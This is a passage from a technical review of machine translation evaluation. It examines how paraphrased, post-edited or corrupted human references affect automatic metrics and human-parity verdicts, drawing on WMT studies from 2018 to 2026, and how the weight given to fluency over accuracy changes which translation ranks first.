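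The two systems differed in only a few choices. The first combined the predictions of four models, while the second did not. On the test set, combining models raised BLEU with ordinary references from 41.1 to 43.6 but lowered it with paraphrases from 13.6 to 13.3. Freitag and colleagues suspect that it favours common, average wording because it promotes phrases on which all the models agree. The systems also differed in the final step, in which a program chose among 50 candidate translations of each sentence, using weights tuned on ordinary references for one system and on paraphrases for the other.

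The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the ordinary references used in development covered 2,998 sentences, about half of them first written in German, while the paraphrases covered only the 1,500 first written in English. This difference probably did not create the second system's advantage. On the English-original half alone, scoring with ordinary references would have penalised training on back-translated German text, a technique that raters favoured and both systems used.

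The quality score combined meaning and grammar, so part of the gain may reflect better German rather than greater accuracy. Even so, the experiment adds to the correlations by showing that the choice of reference can lead developers to build a worse system.

### Revising a reference until it deserves full marks

Zouhar and Bojar tested which of the four Czech references from the earlier study, three from the agency and the optimal one from the scholars, helped metrics most. They took pairs of machine translations of the same passage that human raters had scored at least 25 points apart, and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely six metrics' rankings of these pairs matched the raters' rankings.

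The optimal reference, which the raters liked best, came second with an average tau of 0.147. A standard professional translation came first with 0.154, and the other two reached 0.141 and 0.129. Zouhar and Bojar attribute this to the scholars often restructuring sentences, which makes it harder for a metric to match them with a literal machine translation.

The Czech result seems to contradict the German one, where restructured references improved agreement. But the German study ranked whole systems over nearly 2,000 sentences, so a poor match on one sentence mattered little, while the Czech study judged individual passages in a small data set. With COMET-22, tau for the four Czech references ranged only from 0.189 to 0.195, so their order depends mostly on the other metrics.

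The reference with the lowest average came largely from post-editing the output of one of the competing systems. The earlier raters had ranked it second for quality. A reference that people like can therefore still be a poor basis for scoring systems, possibly because its wording favours the system it came from.

Zouhar and Bojar also tested the versions edited in the earlier study until the raters would give them full marks. The table shows how much average tau changed when the edited version replaced the original.

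| Editors | Lowest-scoring reference | Second lowest | Standard professional | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No translation training | +0.019 | +0.011 | +0.011 | +0.011 |
| Translation students | +0.009 | +0.005 | +0.001 | −0.002 |
| Professional translators | +0.025 | +0.011 | +0.004 | +0.002 |

Agreement improved in 11 of the 12 cases, but only slightly. With the largest gain, 0.025, the metrics ranked about one more pair in a hundred correctly. Edits by untrained editors helped slightly more on average than those by professionals, which is hard to explain if the gain comes only from better translation. For COMET-22, the professionals' edits added at most 0.008.

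The edits also lowered the metrics' raw scores. For the standard professional reference, average BLEU fell from 37.1 to 31.0 and COMET-22 from 84.8 to 83.7. Zouhar and Bojar suggest that editors may have moved the references further from the machine's wording or corrected errors, so fewer phrases matched. A developer who saw only the lower scores might wrongly conclude that the edited references were worse.

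Using several references helped more than editing one. Averaging each metric's scores over all four originals raised tau to 0.166, and adding edited versions raised it further, up to about seven references. But in the German study, BLEU's own method of pooling references did not improve the ranking of systems, perhaps because ordinary references share the same literal style.

### Do current metrics still need references?

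Most of these results concern older metrics, and newer ones can score a translation against the source alone. WMT's evaluations compare metrics that use a reference with closely related metrics that do not. The table gives their average agreement with human ratings, which WMT measured differently in the two years.

| Year | Metric | With a reference | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | MetricX-24 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
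| 2024 | XCOMET | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| 2025 | MetricX-25 | 0.633 | 0.602 |
| 2025 | TASER, based on OpenAI's o3 | 0.698 | 0.666 |

References still improve agreement, though only slightly for the best metric pairs. Translators produced the references from scratch in both years, so these figures measure the benefit of an ordinary reference, not the effect of editing one. But if removing the reference lowers a metric's agreement by only 0.01 to 0.03, editing the reference probably affects that metric less than it affects BLEU, which scores a translation only by comparing it with the reference.

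BLEU is still relevant. It ranked near the bottom in 2024, with 0.589 against COMET-22's 0.688, but in 2025 it scored 0.657 and COMET-22 only 0.624. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the older metrics surprising and cannot fully explain it. They had chosen harder and longer texts and covered many more languages, and some translation systems had been tuned to score well on automatic metrics. In an analysis of selected systems that addressed this tuning, COMET-22 caught up with BLEU when ranking systems, at 0.770 to 0.769. An evaluator in 2026 therefore cannot assume that using a learned metric makes the wording of the reference unimportant.

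### Corrupting references on purpose

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, tested how metrics respond to errors in a reference. They started with human references that people had post-edited, 705 for each of three language pairs, from English into German, Chinese and Korean. They then corrupted each reference in seven ways:

- misspelling some of its words
- replacing parts of it with the source text
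- replacing it with a translation into another language
- replacing it with a neighbouring passage
- adding a neighbouring passage to it
- reversing a statement by adding or removing a negation
- replacing names with other names of the same kind

The machine translation stayed the same, so any change in its score came from the reference. For most of the corruptions, every metric nearly always gave a lower score. Changed names were the exception:

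| Metric | Passages with a higher score after names changed | Same, with the fewest names changed | Pairs of systems reversed, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 98% | 100% | 6 to 8 |
| BERTScore | 95% | 98% | 5 to 7 |
| UniTE | 65% | 77% | 4 to 5 |
| XCOMET | 27% | 38% | 2 to 3 |
| MetricX-24 | 23% | 30% | 1 to 3 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects changed names. This would matter for a reference like H_B, in which some personal names were wrong.

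The chrF results raise a doubt about the test. Scores on this metric, which counts shared sequences of characters, rose by an average of 49 points when few names had changed and by 33 when many had. If the changed names had caused the rise, more changes should have produced a larger one. Replacing a correct name also cannot make a reference more similar to a translation that has the correct name. Something else probably brought the altered references closer to the machine translations, and it may also explain some of the reversed rankings. The language model that changed the names could have reworded other parts of the text.

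Kim and colleagues' scoring is also debatable because it counts a lower score as the right response to a corrupted reference. The translation has not changed, so a metric that checked it against the source would ideally give the same score both times. Evaluators want to avoid the harm of marking down a correct translation because its reference contains the wrong name, and the number of reversed pairs is a better guide to that harm.

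None of the seven corruptions removes content, so REBEAL does not test omission, the main fault in H_B. Adding a passage is the opposite of omitting one, and it nearly always lowered the scores. An easy test would be to delete one detail from each reference and see whether metrics then favour machine translations that omit it, as BLEU does in the Suning example.

### References that resemble an old machine

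Editing a human translation for fluency tends to move the reference away from the literal wording of machine translations, whereas post-editing machine output moves it closer. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes the latter effect at Amazon, where translators had corrected the output of an older English–Hindi system and the company was moving to a newer model.

The older system's output needed less editing to match the corrected versions in 55.3 percent of 24,220 passages, and the newer model's output needed less in 23.7 percent. The two needed the same amount in the rest. This is expected because the translators had started from the older system's output, but it becomes a problem when the corrected versions are used as references to score the newer model.

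Dhaipule and colleagues trained the newer model further in several ways and scored the resulting translations of 5,000 passages against post-edited references. A language model also judged each translation on seven aspects of quality. The table shows the change in the percentage of passages that passed on all seven.

| System | Passing all checks | BLEU | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | – | 37.41 | 83.59 | 55.60 |
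| Trained to imitate the post-edits | +1.8 points | 45.82 | 83.65 | 59.66 |
| Trained with StalePO, their own method | +14.9 points | 36.37 | 82.86 | 52.19 |

The system with by far the largest improvement in quality scored lowest on all three metrics. Professional translators confirmed the improvement on 2,000 passages, where the pass rate rose by 13.8 points. Vocabulary explains part of the mismatch between the scores and the translators' judgments. The company's style guide asked for everyday English loanwords, such as the one for "enter", but the references often had a formal Hindi word, so a translation that followed the guide lost points.

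StalePO's lower scores may partly reflect a real loss of accuracy. It improved style and fluency, but the share of passages that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points according to the language model and 3.5 according to the translators. BLEU also did not fall with every improvement, since another training method raised the overall pass rate by 7.4 points and BLEU to 41.04. Imitating the post-edits raised BLEU by 8.4 points but hardly changed the pass rate, so most of that BLEU increase came from copying the references' wording.

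The same bias could affect WMT's 2026 evaluation, for which translators were encouraged to start from machine output. The system that supplied the first version, or one that produces similar output, could gain an advantage. Zouhar and Bojar mention an older remedy, which is to post-edit each system's output separately and score the system against its own corrected version. A mismatch then usually indicates an error rather than a different choice of words, but every new system needs a new reference.

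## How does the choice of reference change the verdict on parity?

In the 2020 experiment, the machine lost to H_A on the accuracy of whole articles and reached statistical parity with H_B, but the difference between those two results could be due to chance. Other researchers have also compared the same machines with several human translations of the same texts, and in some cases the verdict clearly changes with the human translation.

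### Three references for one system

Hassan and colleagues included three human translations in their 2018 evaluation of Chinese news. The parity claim is based on H_A, which translators made from scratch. The team also commissioned a version made by correcting Google Translate output, and added WMT's original reference, which they knew contained errors. The table shows average accuracy scores from three rounds of rating the same sentences. Every translation scored significantly higher than those in the groups below it.

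| Translation | Score | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 | 1 |
| Human, from scratch (H_A) | 68.5 | 1 |
| Human correction of Google Translate | 67.3 | 2 |
| Sogou, the best system at WMT in 2017 | 62.3 | 3 |
| WMT's original reference | 62.1 | 3 |
| Microsoft's public service | 56.0 | 4 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 | 4 |

Microsoft's system is at parity with H_A but significantly better than the other two human translations. Sogou's system is at parity with WMT's original reference. A researcher with only that reference could have claimed parity for Sogou's system, which scored almost seven points lower than Microsoft's.

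The result for the post-edited reference is less stable than the table suggests. In the second and third rounds, taken separately, the reference did not differ significantly from Microsoft's systems. For the first round, the paper's text reports a significant difference but its table does not. The team also had three other samples of sentences rated. In one, the post-edited reference was significantly worse than Microsoft's systems. In the other two, it did not differ significantly from the best system (67.1 for the reference against 65.3, and 63.4 against 65.2).

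H_A scored higher than the best system in all three of these extra samples, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. None of these leads is significant alone. The combined lead is about 0.07 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.03 (p ≈ 0.03), if the scores are treated as independent. They were not, because three people rated each sentence. Hassan and colleagues also avoided combining samples because they feared it would distort the standardized scores. Still, the figures suggest that parity with H_A depended partly on which sentences the raters saw.

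### The German–English claim of 2019

WMT's 2019 evaluation put Facebook's German–English system at parity with a human translation. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, points out that this evaluation used two human translations. Raters compared every competing translation with one of them, which Toral calls REF. The other, HUMAN, competed with the machines, and its score did not differ significantly from Facebook's.

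Toral suspected that HUMAN had been marked down because its wording differed from REF's. With BLEU used as a measure of similarity, REF was much closer to the machine translation (35.9) than to HUMAN, the other human translation (21.9). The score between the machine translation and HUMAN was 26.5.

To avoid this bias, Toral had two professional translators rank all three versions of 317 sentences against the German source. The translators saw the neighbouring source sentences and could open the whole document.

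| Comparison | Preferences | p |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAN to machine | 325 to 219 | < 0.001 |
| REF to machine | 255 to 274 | 0.4 |
| HUMAN to REF | 333 to 230 | < 0.001 |

An evaluator would have found parity using only REF as the human translation, but a clear human lead using only HUMAN. Excluding ties, HUMAN won 60 percent of its comparisons with the machine and REF won 48 percent. This difference of 11.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 3 points, and it remains significant if the counts are halved to allow for two people judging each sentence (p ≈ 0.007). The corresponding difference between H_A and H_B was only 3.5 points. Toral's translators also ranked all three versions of a sentence together, so their preferences among them could not be circular. The German–English case is therefore much stronger evidence than the 2020 experiment that the choice of human translation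 can decide the verdict.

A third rater, who knew German well but was not a translator, disagreed with the professionals, preferring the machine to REF by 186 to 69 and to HUMAN by 209 to 59. With either reference, this rater's verdict would have been that the machine was better than people.

Toral tested two other claims from the same year. WMT had found Facebook's English–German system better than the human translation, but Toral's translators had no significant preference (222 for the human translation, 210 for the system's), which supports parity rather than superiority. For English to Russian, where WMT had found parity, they preferred the human translation by 499 to 406 (p < 0.01). Toral had only one human translation for each direction. In the paraphrasing study described earlier, a second German reference for the same test set scored slightly higher than WMT's own, so the German system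 might not reach parity if compared with that reference.

### A post-edited reference that beat the machines

In 2020, WMT told translation agencies not to use machine translation when making references. In *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation* (2021), Kloudová, Bojar and Popel found that the agency responsible for the Czech reference had mostly corrected the output of a system called Online-B, which the agency later admitted.

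BLEU scores had raised the suspicion. Against the official reference, Online-B scored 41.1 and the best system 35.9, although human raters had given Online-B only 70.5 points and the best system 82.8. Against two new references that translators made from scratch, the best system outscored Online-B by 36.5 to 31.1 on one and 30.2 to 26.4 on the other.

WMT's raters judged accuracy from the English source and did not know which translation was the reference. They gave the post-edited reference 85.6 points, significantly more than any machine translation. Kloudová and colleagues had 18 people rate 90 of the articles again from 0 to 10. The reference averaged 8.17, the best system 7.39 and Online-B 5.62. But the editor had missed some serious mistakes. In one article, an invitation to a "Taco Tuesday" dinner at a mansion became an invitation to dinner at a restaurant called "Taco Tuesday" near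 the mansion.

This reference beat every machine, while Microsoft's post-edited reference lost to the strongest ones. You therefore can't predict the verdict just from knowing that a reference was post-edited, because it also depends on the editor's work and the quality of the competing machines. The two new Czech references were not ready in time for the ratings, so it is unclear whether a translation from scratch would have led by more.

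The same BLEU clue appears in Microsoft's data. Google Translate, which had the lowest human score, reached 33.6 BLEU against WMT's original Chinese–English reference, while Microsoft's best system reached 28.1. Against H_A, Google scored 17.7 and Microsoft 20.7. Some of the original reference was probably corrected Google output, which fits what Hassan and colleagues had seen crowd workers do. Google's system may instead have learned from the reference, since Microsoft collected the system's output in October 2017, after WMT had released the test set.

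### The same references under different raters

The 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues shows how much the effect of the reference depends on the rating method. They compared ten translations of WMT's 2020 English–German test set: two standard human translations, one that linguists had paraphrased as much as possible, and seven machine translations. The table shows each translation's rank and score, except in the WMT column, which shows only the rank.

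| Translation | WMT's raters | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1st | 1st (5.31) | 1st (5.16) | 1st (0.75) |
| Human A | 4th | 2nd (5.20) | 2nd (4.90) | 2nd (0.91) |
| Human, paraphrased | 10th | 5th (5.04) | 3rd (4.32) | 3rd (1.41) |
| Tohoku (machine) | 3rd | 3rd (5.11) | 4th (3.95) | 4th (2.02) |
| OPPO (machine) | 2nd | 6th (5.03) | 5th (3.79) | 5th (2.25) |

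WMT's raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked Human B above all seven machines, Human A below two of them and the paraphrase below all seven. With these ratings, the verdict on parity depends on which human translation the evaluator chooses. When professional translators marked individual errors, all three human translations beat every machine.

Free wording is harder to check, but that probably explains only part of the paraphrase's lower scores. Professionals who had to point to specific errors found more in the paraphrase than in the two standard translations. Its accuracy errors came to 0.91 points per segment, against 0.47 and 0.58, and it also had more fluency errors. But the professionals still ranked it above every machine translation system, which suggests that WMT's raters had been too hard on it.

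The paraphrase scored 0.61 points higher than the best machine translation, about half the lead of the standard translations (1.27 and 1.11). Heavy rewriting therefore seems to have narrowed the gap between human and machine without closing it.

For Chinese to English, crowd workers compared the translations with a human reference instead of the source. They ranked the other human translation last, behind all eight machines. Professionals using MQM gave the two human translations 3.43 and 3.62 error points and the best machine 5.03. A low ranking therefore doesn't show that a human translation is bad, especially if the raters judged it by its resemblance to another translation.

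### Human references at WMT from 2022 to 2025

Human references soon lost first place even under professional error marking. In REBEAL, Kim and colleagues collected the results of WMT's MQM evaluations from 2022 to 2024, in which raters marked errors in both the human references and the machine translations.

| Year | Languages | Rank of human reference | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
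| 2022 | English–German | 1 and 3 of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1 of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1 of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1 of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12 of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6 and 9 of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8 of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2 of 15 | 31.8% |

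A human reference came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. The choice of reference still mattered in both English–German evaluations that had two references. In 2022, one machine system ranked above one reference and below the other. In 2024, two systems did, and five others ranked above both.

A rank doesn't show whether the differences between translations are significant. WMT's annual reports give a more cautious measure, the winning cluster, which is the top group of translations that significantly outperform everything below it. Human references were in the winning cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), but for only 6 of 15 in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025).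 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall in 2025.

The fall from 64 to 40 percent is not a reliable measure of progress, because the languages and texts changed. But some of the changes in 2025 should have made translation harder for the machines. For news, speech and social media, WMT selected source texts that a program predicted would be difficult to translate. For the Czech speech texts, the human translators worked from human-corrected transcripts, while the machines received automatic transcripts and could also use the original recordings. Human references were still outside the winning cluster in nine language pairs.

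### The 2026 evaluation

Human translations did better again in 2026, at least in the overall ranking. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyses WMT's released human ratings, which use a scale from 0 to 100. Human translation from scratch scored highest of the 44 entries in the 16 language pairs studied. Post-edited machine output came eighth when ratings were averaged over segments and second when averaged over documents.

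The averaging method matters because each spoken document is a single segment, whereas a software document in the sample has about 25. Averaging over documents therefore gives speech far more weight than averaging over segments does. Human translations did comparatively well on speech, but some of their lead there may come from a better source text. According to WMT, the references and the human evaluation were based on corrected transcripts, while the machines received raw transcripts that could contain errors.

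The ranking also combines different languages. Human translations of either kind were available for only six of the 16 language pairs, and the two kinds mostly covered different pairs. Kanojia and colleagues compared both kinds with their own entry on shared segments, which is fairer. Their entry was a set of machine translations chosen largely by a program to serve as references. Translations from scratch were 5.7 points better than this entry, and post-edited translations were 5.8 points better.

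But the machine-made entry was weaker in some languages than in others. Kanojia and colleagues report how far it trailed six strong systems, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in each language pair. Combining these figures suggests that translation from scratch scored about two points above the six systems' average, and post-editing about one point below it. These estimates are rough because the human translations covered only some of the segments. Even so, they make the human lead look much less decisive than first place among 44 does.

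With speech excluded and every document counted equally, post-editing was one point ahead of the machine-made entry, and the difference was not significant. By the statistical definition, post-editing was therefore at parity with an entry that ranked only 20th when averaged over documents. The comparison covers 178 documents, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to look for errors in accuracy, fluency and consistency. This evaluation ranked post-edited human translations far above those made from scratch. Post-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3 across their language pairs, while translations from scratch averaged 13.3, behind eleven machine systems. For Czech to German, which had both kinds, the post-edited translation ranked 1st and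 the one from scratch 15th.

Kim and colleagues suggest two explanations. The judge may score polished translations higher than first drafts, or it may score text that follows the source closely higher than freer translations written from scratch. The human ratings make it doubtful that the translations from scratch were simply rough drafts. A bias towards literal wording would also resemble the 2020 result, in which WMT's raters ranked the German paraphrase last. But the human and automatic rankings cover different sets of languages, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

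### Was fluency editing responsible?

These cases show that an evaluator can reach a different verdict by using a different human translation. Most provide little evidence that heavy editing for fluency made the difference. Nobody has published the editing history of Toral's REF and HUMAN or of most WMT references. Where part of the history is known, as with the corrected Google output in Microsoft's study and the 2020 Czech reference, people had usually started from a machine translation.

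The German paraphrase is the closest parallel to the 2020 warning, because linguists heavily rewrote a human translation and the result had more errors than two standard translations. But the linguists were trying to change the wording as much as possible, not to make it read better. The paraphrase also had more fluency errors than either standard translation, so it hardly shows that rewriting traded accuracy for fluency.

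Toral's case fits the warning even less well. A heavy fluency edit usually moves a translation away from a machine's literal wording, but REF, the version against which the machine reached parity, was closer to the machine translation than HUMAN was. The translators preferred HUMAN to REF, which may have been a literal translation or even corrected machine output.

Human translations can also lose content when they aren't known to have been edited for fluency. In the Chinese–English part of their 2021 study, Freitag and colleagues found more omissions in the two human translations than in the machine translations (0.65 error points per segment against 0.51), as well as more unsupported additions. The human translations still scored better overall because they had only about half as many error points for mistranslation (1.69 against 3.22). Freitag and colleagues suggest that translators sometimes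 sacrifice accuracy for fluency. If so, this can happen during drafting, and a reference can have many omissions without having been carelessly edited.

Careless literal translation can lose content too. Zouhar and colleagues quote an agency's Czech translation of a sentence about the tennis player Serena Williams, fined by the All England Club, "which hosts the Wimbledon tournament". The Czech omits "Wimbledon" and uses "turnament", copied from English, instead of the normal "turnaj". It also leaves the name Williams without its Czech feminine ending, directly after the names of two news organizations, which makes the sentence confusing. A translation student corrected all three problems. Since this reference was awkward as well as incomplete, too much polishing is unlikely to explain the omission.

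### Weak references or better machines?

The decline of human references since 2022 could mean that WMT's references are poor or that machines now translate better than ordinary professionals. Both explanations have support, and which one fits better seems to depend on the language.

The 2023 Chinese–English reference ranked 12th of 16, probably because it was a poor translation, since human references won the other two MQM evaluations that year. In the editing study by Liu and colleagues, the best machine translation ranked between WMT's reference and a newly commissioned human translation in both language pairs, so the choice of reference would have decided whether humans or the machine came out ahead. WMT's reference was the worse of the two human translations for Chinese to English but the better one for English to German.

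A weak reference is a less likely explanation for the 2024 English–Spanish result. Raters found errors in only 18.6 percent of the reference's segments, the lowest share in the table, yet seven machines did better. That share also depends on the raters and the texts, so it does not prove that the reference was excellent, but a weak reference would normally have more visible errors. A weak reference is also a less likely explanation for the English–German result from the same year, because five machines beat two separate human translations.

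Human translation came first in 2026, when machines were presumably stronger than in 2024, which suggests that machines had not overtaken professionals everywhere by 2024. The corrected transcripts may explain some of the 2026 result, and the languages probably explain more. The translations from scratch included Icelandic and Estonian, for which machines have far less training text than for Spanish or German. Most plausibly, the best machines match or surpass ordinary professional translations in some widely used languages, and weak references exaggerate their lead in others.

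Whether a weak reference makes the comparison unfair depends on the claim. A newspaper deciding whether to replace its translation agency needs to know whether the machine's translations are as good as the agency's usual work, including its omissions and hurried sentences. An ordinary reference is suitable for that comparison if it represents that work. A researcher who claims that machines translate as well as skilled people needs a much better reference, because beating a translation that omits "Wimbledon" from a report about Wimbledon is not enough to support the claim.

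## What if the machine is more accurate and the human more fluent?

Most verdicts on parity rest on accuracy alone or on one overall score. An editor who improves fluency at the expense of content produces a human translation that reads better than the machine's but may keep less of the meaning, and neither kind of score can show that. Suppose three translations of one text get these invented scores out of 100:

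| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human draft | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Human draft after a heavy fluency edit | 84 | 86 | 85 |
| Machine | 86 | 78 | 82 |

The average is 85 before and after the edit, so an evaluator who looks only at averages won't notice that the edit removed content. An evaluator who looks only at accuracy sees the machine go from four points behind the human to two ahead, but misses the gain in fluency. Two studies published five years apart scored accuracy and fluency separately and found real cases of a machine ahead on accuracy and a human ahead on fluency.

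### An English–Czech system against an agency

At WMT in 2018, CUBBITT, a system from Charles University in Prague, scored significantly higher than an agency's translation from English into Czech. Raters judged single sentences in random order, although the agency's translators had worked on whole articles. If a translator moved a detail into the next sentence, a rater could count it as an omission in the first sentence and an addition in the second.

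Popel, Tomkova and colleagues (2020), in *Transforming machine translation*, therefore asked people to rate the same translations again in context. The team had built CUBBITT, but the raters did not know that one of the translations came from a machine. The raters, all native Czech speakers, were six professional translators with at least eight years' experience, three translation scholars and seven non-professionals with excellent English. Each saw the English article beside the two translations and scored about ten consecutive sentences from 0 to 10 for accuracy, fluency and overall quality. One non-professional failed a check with scrambled sentences. The other 15 raters scored 512 different sentences from 53 news articles, all originally written in English.

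The table shows how often each translation of a sentence got the higher score. The rest were ties.

| Raters | Quality | Machine higher | Human higher | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-professionals | Accuracy | 52% | 26% | < 0.001 |
| Non-professionals | Fluency | 26% | 48% | < 0.001 |
| Non-professionals | Overall | 41% | 38% | 0.6 |
| Professional translators | Accuracy | 49% | 33% | < 0.001 |
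| Professional translators | Fluency | 23% | 64% | < 0.001 |
| Professional translators | Overall | 32% | 56% | < 0.001 |

The non-professionals' overall scores put the machine at parity with the agency by the statistical definition, but they rated the machine much more accurate and the human translation much more fluent, and the two differences cancelled out. Professional translators saw the same two differences but rated the human translation clearly better overall. Popel and colleagues estimated how much each quality counted towards the overall scores and concluded that professionals gave fluency more weight. The professionals also saw a wider gap in fluency, which would have favoured the human translation even with equal weights.

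A summary that mentions only overall quality can easily be wrong here. Libovický (2020), in *Machine Translation Weekly 52*, wrote that the machine's translations were better overall, more accurate and slightly less fluent. But neither group of raters found the machine better overall, and when Popel and colleagues pooled all 15 raters, the human translation was rated higher.

The machine's lead in accuracy is fairly secure for these texts. Sentences from one article are not fully independent, but even if half of them added no information, the professionals' preference would still be significant (p about 0.02). It is less clear how far the result applies to other human translations, because only one agency supplied the reference.

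Six of the raters also classified the errors in 405 sentences. The machine had significantly fewer omissions, additions and shifts of meaning, while the human translation had fewer errors with ambiguous words and fewer fluency errors other than grammar and spelling. The machine translated each sentence separately, and 11.7 percent of its sentences had an error that depended on context, compared with 5.2 percent of the agency's. When Popel and colleagues left out sentences with such errors, the non-professionals preferred the machine overall, by 49 to 29 percent.

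### Objections from the journal's reviewers

One reviewer asked whether the details missing from the human translation mattered. The reviewer wrote that translators under time pressure can be loose, and that a person who conveys nine facts out of ten may have dropped the least important one.

In reply, the team gave examples of small slips that changed the meaning. In one, the English source described an event as a player's "first Scottish appearance" since the Scottish Open in 2013. The translator left out the first "Scottish", perhaps because it seemed redundant, so Czech readers would think the player had not competed anywhere since 2013. Someone polishing the Czech without the source could delete the word for the same reason. In another example, the translator misread "conservation groups" as "conservative groups", which is not a matter of style. The team conceded that other omissions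 were trivial, but raters could deduct less for those.

The same reviewer objected that poor human translations are easy to beat and that the team had not examined the quality of this one. The team answered that many clients cannot afford the best translation an expert could produce with unlimited time, and instead buy agency work done under time pressure. The reviewer accepted this answer. In the published article, the team suggests that future evaluations use references from several agencies, ideally at different prices.

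Another reviewer pointed out that in WMT's 2019 evaluation, which did show raters the context, the human translation scored significantly higher than CUBBITT. Popel and colleagues replied that the results were similar, because the machine had reached 95.3 percent of the human score in 2019 and 94.8 percent for overall quality in their own study. This is weak support, because the articles, rating scales and raters were all different. They also noted that the 2019 agency had instructions not to add or remove information, since such changes had been a major source of accuracy errors in the 2018 reference. The new instructions may have removed the machine's advantage in accuracy, but nobody can check this because WMT collected only one score per translation.

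### Thirteen linguists and eight Russian translations

In results first published in November 2025, Popov and colleagues found a similar split with newer systems. They took 497 segments of news, literary texts, social media and speech, each about a paragraph long, from WMT's 2024 English–Russian test set. For each segment, they compared the human reference with the seven machine translations that had scored best at WMT.

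The raters were 13 professional translators who had passed tests and interviews. Following a method called RATE, each rater looked at all eight translations of a segment, marked every error with a type and a severity from 1 to 5, and then scored accuracy and fluency separately out of 100. Raters spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each translation of a segment.

The table shows the three best translations. The last two columns are error totals, so lower is better.

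| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Average | Errors, standard weights | Errors, severities added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 80.81 | 87.08 | 83.94 | 9.38 | 12.15 |
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 | 83.87 | 8.21 | 11.25 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 80.60 | 9.27 | 12.56 |

The human reference ranked first on the average of accuracy and fluency, third on errors with standard weights, and second when error severities were added up. Popov and colleagues report that the top three did not differ significantly on the last measure. They write that the best machines may have surpassed human translation in accuracy, but only two of the seven machines were more accurate than the human reference, and the comparison used just one reference. The other five were behind the reference on both accuracy and fluency.

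WMT's raters had worked much faster. Popov and colleagues put their median time at 34 seconds per segment, and Kocmi and colleagues report an average of 23 seconds for English to Russian. On the segments in the new study, the WMT raters had marked 0.65 errors per segment, compared with 4.66 for the linguists. The WMT raters' scores, from 0 to 100, put Dubformer first with 90.5 and the human reference third with 89.1, but did not statistically separate seven of the eight translations. Their error marks put the human reference first. The linguists ranked the reference first on scores and third on errors.

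The extra errors do not seem to be quibbles. The linguists judged only 0.33 errors per segment to be negligible or arguable, and they marked 1.74 major errors per segment, compared with 0.22 for WMT's raters. They also found 90 percent of the errors that WMT's raters marked, while WMT's raters found only 21 percent of the errors the linguists marked. Part of that difference is automatic, because people who mark more text will overlap more with anyone else's marks.

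Popov and colleagues also had in-house evaluators use WMT's method. They were native Russian speakers with good English, but did not need a degree or translation experience. They took about 2.5 minutes per segment and ranked the human reference third, with 73.0 points against 76.0 for Dubformer and 75.5 for Claude 3.5. As in the Czech study, the professionals judged the human translation more favorably overall than these evaluators did. Here the difference may come from the method, because WMT's scale mainly describes how much meaning a translation preserves, whereas the linguists' average gives fluency half the weight.

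### How the weight on fluency picks the winner

Any overall score gives fluency some weight, even if nobody states it. If w is the weight on fluency, between 0 and 1, the overall score is:

score = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × fluency

With the linguists' scores, this gives 80.81 + 6.27w for the human reference, 83.65 + 0.43w for Dubformer and 82.39 − 3.59w for Claude 3.5. The human reference overtakes Claude 3.5 when w reaches 0.16 and Dubformer when w reaches 0.49.

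| Weight on fluency | Human reference | Dubformer | Claude 3.5 | Rank of human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.4 | 83.7 | 82.0 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 82.7 | 83.8 | 81.3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 1, by 0.07 points |
| 0.7 | 85.2 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 1 |

The seemingly neutral choice to weight accuracy and fluency equally puts the human reference ahead. If fluency had counted for 45 percent of the score, a machine would have ranked first.

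Error scores also implicitly weight accuracy against fluency. Suppose a human translation has one mistranslation of severity 4 and a machine translation has three awkward phrases of severity 3. Under the standard weights, a major error (severity 4 or 5) adds five penalty points and a minor error (severity 2 or 3) adds one, so the machine translation scores better, with 3 points to the human translation's 5. Adding up the severities instead reverses the ranking, with 4 points for the human translation and 9 for the machine translation. The linguists gave mistranslations an average severity of 3.99 and fluency errors 2.80, so the standard weights usually favour the more accurate translation over the more fluent one.

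Evaluators can publish separate scores for accuracy and fluency instead of choosing one weighting for everyone. Popov and colleagues have released their ratings, and Popel, Tomková and Tomek (2020), in *Manual Re-evaluation of Translation Quality of WMT 2018 English-Czech systems*, did the same for the Czech study. A publisher who cares more about style than WMT does can then recalculate the results with its own weighting.

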